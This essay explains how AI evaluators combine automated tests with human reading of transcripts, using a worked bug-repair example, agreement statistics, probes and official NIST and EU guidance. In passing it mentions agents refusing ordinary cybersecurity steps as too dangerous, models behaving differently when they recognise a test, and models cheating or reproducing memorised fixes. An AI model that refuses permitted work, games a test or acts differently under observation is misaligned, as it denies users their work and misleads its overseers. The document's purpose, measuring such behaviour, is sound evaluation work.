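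In a worked example from Dubois and colleagues, agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The researchers read transcripts of some of the failures and saw that agents were refusing important steps as too dangerous or stopping halfway. They searched all the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but agents often phrased their refusals differently. So they defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a language model use them to classify whole transcripts.

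So people reading without a script found something that evaluators could then add to a list. But Dubois and colleagues stress that establishing a finding takes a systematic count, not just exploration.

Judges who struggle to say how good a repair is may still be able to say which of two repairs is better. Carro and colleagues include such pairwise comparisons among the tasks that evaluators commonly set. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the choices into one number for each system:

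P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If reviewers prefer system A's repair 75% of the time, a − b is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The reviewers don't have to name any criteria. But the formula assumes that one number per system is enough, and no three numbers fit if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Comparisons also don't show whether either repair is good enough to use, so the team will need some accept-or-reject verdicts too.

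New judges can learn from shared cases, for example by each assessing the same twenty repairs alone, then comparing their verdicts and discussing the differences. They can learn unwritten standards this way, but may pick up an experienced colleague's prejudices just as easily. The shared cases should therefore include some with known outcomes, such as a repair that everyone liked but that broke the program a month later.

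### Checking the judges

Two judges can give the same verdict quite often by chance. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed share of matching verdicts, p_o, with the share expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two reviewers each accept 30 of 60 repairs and give the same verdict on 48, or 80%. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If each reviewer instead accepts 54 of the 60 and they still agree on 48, the agreement expected by chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and kappa falls to −0.11. In this second case, each reviewer rejected six repairs, with none in common. For larger groups of judges, Dubois and colleagues recommend related measures named after Fleiss and Krippendorff.

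Judges can agree and all be wrong, so evaluators also need to look for bias. Dubois and colleagues advise keeping human raters unaware of what the researchers expect to find and showing them the material in random order. Language models that act as judges tend to prefer longer answers and sometimes favour their own answers or those of similar models. To test for a length preference, an evaluator can add wordy comments to a repair, without changing what the code does, and see whether its rating rises. For pairwise comparisons, she can show each pair in both orders.

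Reading also takes a lot of skilled work. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes per repair, 60 repairs take 40 hours in total. The transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that reviewers may miss something important in them, even with automated help.

The most serious difficulty for the joint-reading view is that outsiders can't check a verdict that depends on a feel for the code. Evaluators can publish the transcripts, and reviewers can point to the lines that worried them, but if the view is right, the reasons reviewers give will be incomplete.

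An outsider can still check whether their forecasts come true. Before a model attempts 50 new bugs, reviewers who have read its earlier work could give the probability that it will repair each one. Someone else could calculate the same probabilities from a list of ability levels. The Brier score then measures both sets of forecasts in the same way:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 for a good repair and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the reviewers' forecasts are regularly better than the list's, the list is missing something. If they are regularly worse, the company can save 40 hours. The two sides should agree beforehand on what counts as a good repair, or they will be forecasting different things.

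### A worked decision about bug repair

Suppose a company tries a model on 200 bug reports, drawn at random from its own records, and 120 of the repairs pass the tests. The company picks 60 of these 120 at random. It mixes them with 60 human repairs that it knows to be good, because they have worked well for years. Reviewers who don't know where each repair came from accept 30 of the model's repairs and 42 of the human ones. This gives three figures:

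share that pass the tests = 120/200 = 60%

share that pass and that reviewers accept = 60% × 30/60 = 30%

share adjusted for strict reviewers = 30% / (42/60) = 30% / 0.7 = 43%

The 30% figure depends on treating every repair that failed the tests as unacceptable. Reviewers could check this by examining 20 of the 80 failures. If they accepted one, the figure would rise by 40% × 1/20, or two percentage points.

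The 43% estimates how many repairs are really sound. Like METR's adjustment, it assumes that reviewers are equally strict with sound repairs by models and by people. It also assumes that they never accept a bad repair, which is optimistic. If reviewers accept 10% of bad repairs, then the sound share s of the passing repairs satisfies this equation:

0.7s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.5

That makes s 67%, and the adjusted figure falls from 43% to 40%. The company can estimate how often reviewers accept bad repairs by planting a few bad ones, such as a repair that adds an hour to every meeting.

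To get confidence intervals, we can use the fact that a proportion p from n cases has a squared relative error of about (1 − p)/(np). When independent proportions are multiplied or divided, these squared errors add up. For the 30%, the sum is

0.4/120 + 0.5/30 = 0.02

The square root is 0.14, so the standard error is 14% of 30%, or 4.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 22% to 38%. The adjusted figure also depends on the 60 human repairs, which add 0.3/42 to the sum and widen the interval.

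| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 60% | 53–67% | Which version of the model to try next, and how many repairs reviewers will have to read |
| Passes, and reviewers accept it | 30% | 22–38% | Whether the model will save the company time |
| Adjusted for strict reviewers | 43% | 29–57% | How the model's work compares with a person's |

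For 1,000 bug reports, reviewers would read about 600 repairs and accept 300. If a review takes 15 minutes and a programmer needs two hours to write a repair, the company would spend 150 hours on review and save 600 hours of programming. At the low end of the interval, with 220 accepted repairs, it would save 440 hours. Using the 43% here would overstate the savings, because reviewers will keep rejecting sound repairs at their usual rate.

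The 43% is the better figure for comparing the model with a programmer, since it doesn't penalise the model for the reviewers' strictness. The company would still need to know what share of the same 200 bugs a programmer would repair soundly. It can't get that number from the 60 human repairs, because it chose them on the basis that they had worked.

None of the three figures justifies letting the model change the software unsupervised. Even on the optimistic assumption, only 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of the repairs that pass the tests are sound. If the company installed all 600 of these repairs without review, about 170 would be unsound. Some of those might be merely clumsy, so reviewers should record why they reject each repair. A perfect result wouldn't have been enough either, because the failure rate could still be about 5% even if reviewers accepted 60 repairs out of 60.

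### What features and probes can add

Readings from inside the model wouldn't change these percentages directly, but reviewers could use them to decide where to look. Suppose the model saw the published fix for an old bug during training and now reproduces it from memory. The transcript may look normal, with no web searches and no forbidden files opened. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish attempts on bugs known to be in the training data from attempts on new bugs.

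Suppose this probe flags 15 of the 120 passing repairs as likely to come from memory. That is a reason to check those repairs, but it doesn't prove the model remembered them, because the probe may be responding to something else about old bugs, such as dated code. The company can test this by altering the 15 bugs, for example by moving each fault into a different function, and running the model again. It should also alter the bugs from 15 repairs that the probe didn't flag, in case the alteration itself makes bugs harder to fix.

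If the model now fails 9 of the flagged bugs and only 1 of the others, memory probably explains most of the difference. Without those nine, the score would be 111/200, or 55.5%. In this example, the probe helped evaluators find an unintended route to success that neither the tests nor the transcripts revealed. Conversely, evaluators could use a feature associated with refusal to find failures where the model declined to try, then repeat those tasks with other instructions.

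A repair can still be faulty when a probe gives no warning, since the probe can miss what the model relies on. Outsiders can take these readings from a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its activations.

### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance on testing AI is mostly about fixed tests, which human judges are meant to check. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on how to set objectives, choose and run benchmarks, and report the results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks and states that these can't meet every evaluation objective. In August, NIST published another draft, on tailoring assessments to a particular organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

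NIST has also tried combining different kinds of evidence in its ARIA programme. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers and arranges the results in a tree, so a reader can start from a summary and then look at the measurements beneath it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped write Dubois and colleagues' guide to reading transcripts. Evaluators following the guide start with open-ended reading, then move to defined categories, which they validate against human labels. For subjective qualities such as tone, the guide recommends several human raters because they will often disagree.

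The International Network, whose members include Britain and the United States, builds on the NIST draft in its guidance on automated tests. It asks evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and to read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. It also warns that automation can steer evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score by machine. It asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test, since models may behave differently when they do. The guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, the step in which evaluators use a score to support a claim about a capability.

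The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in combining the two approaches. It is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission had independent experts draft the part on the most advanced models, and the Future of Life Institute has a copy online, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

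Signatories can use benchmarks, but they must also do open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, such as biological weapons. The teams get access to the model's activations where appropriate, and the code gives 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Signatories must also try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as someone trying to misuse it would.

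Developers report their results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few. If a model cheated on 10% of its attempts, the chance of seeing at least one case among five samples would be

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should whenever a decision depends on a high or low score.

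The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. Benchmark scores can therefore help to exempt a developer from outside evaluation, even though outside evaluators might have found a new ability that the benchmarks don't cover.
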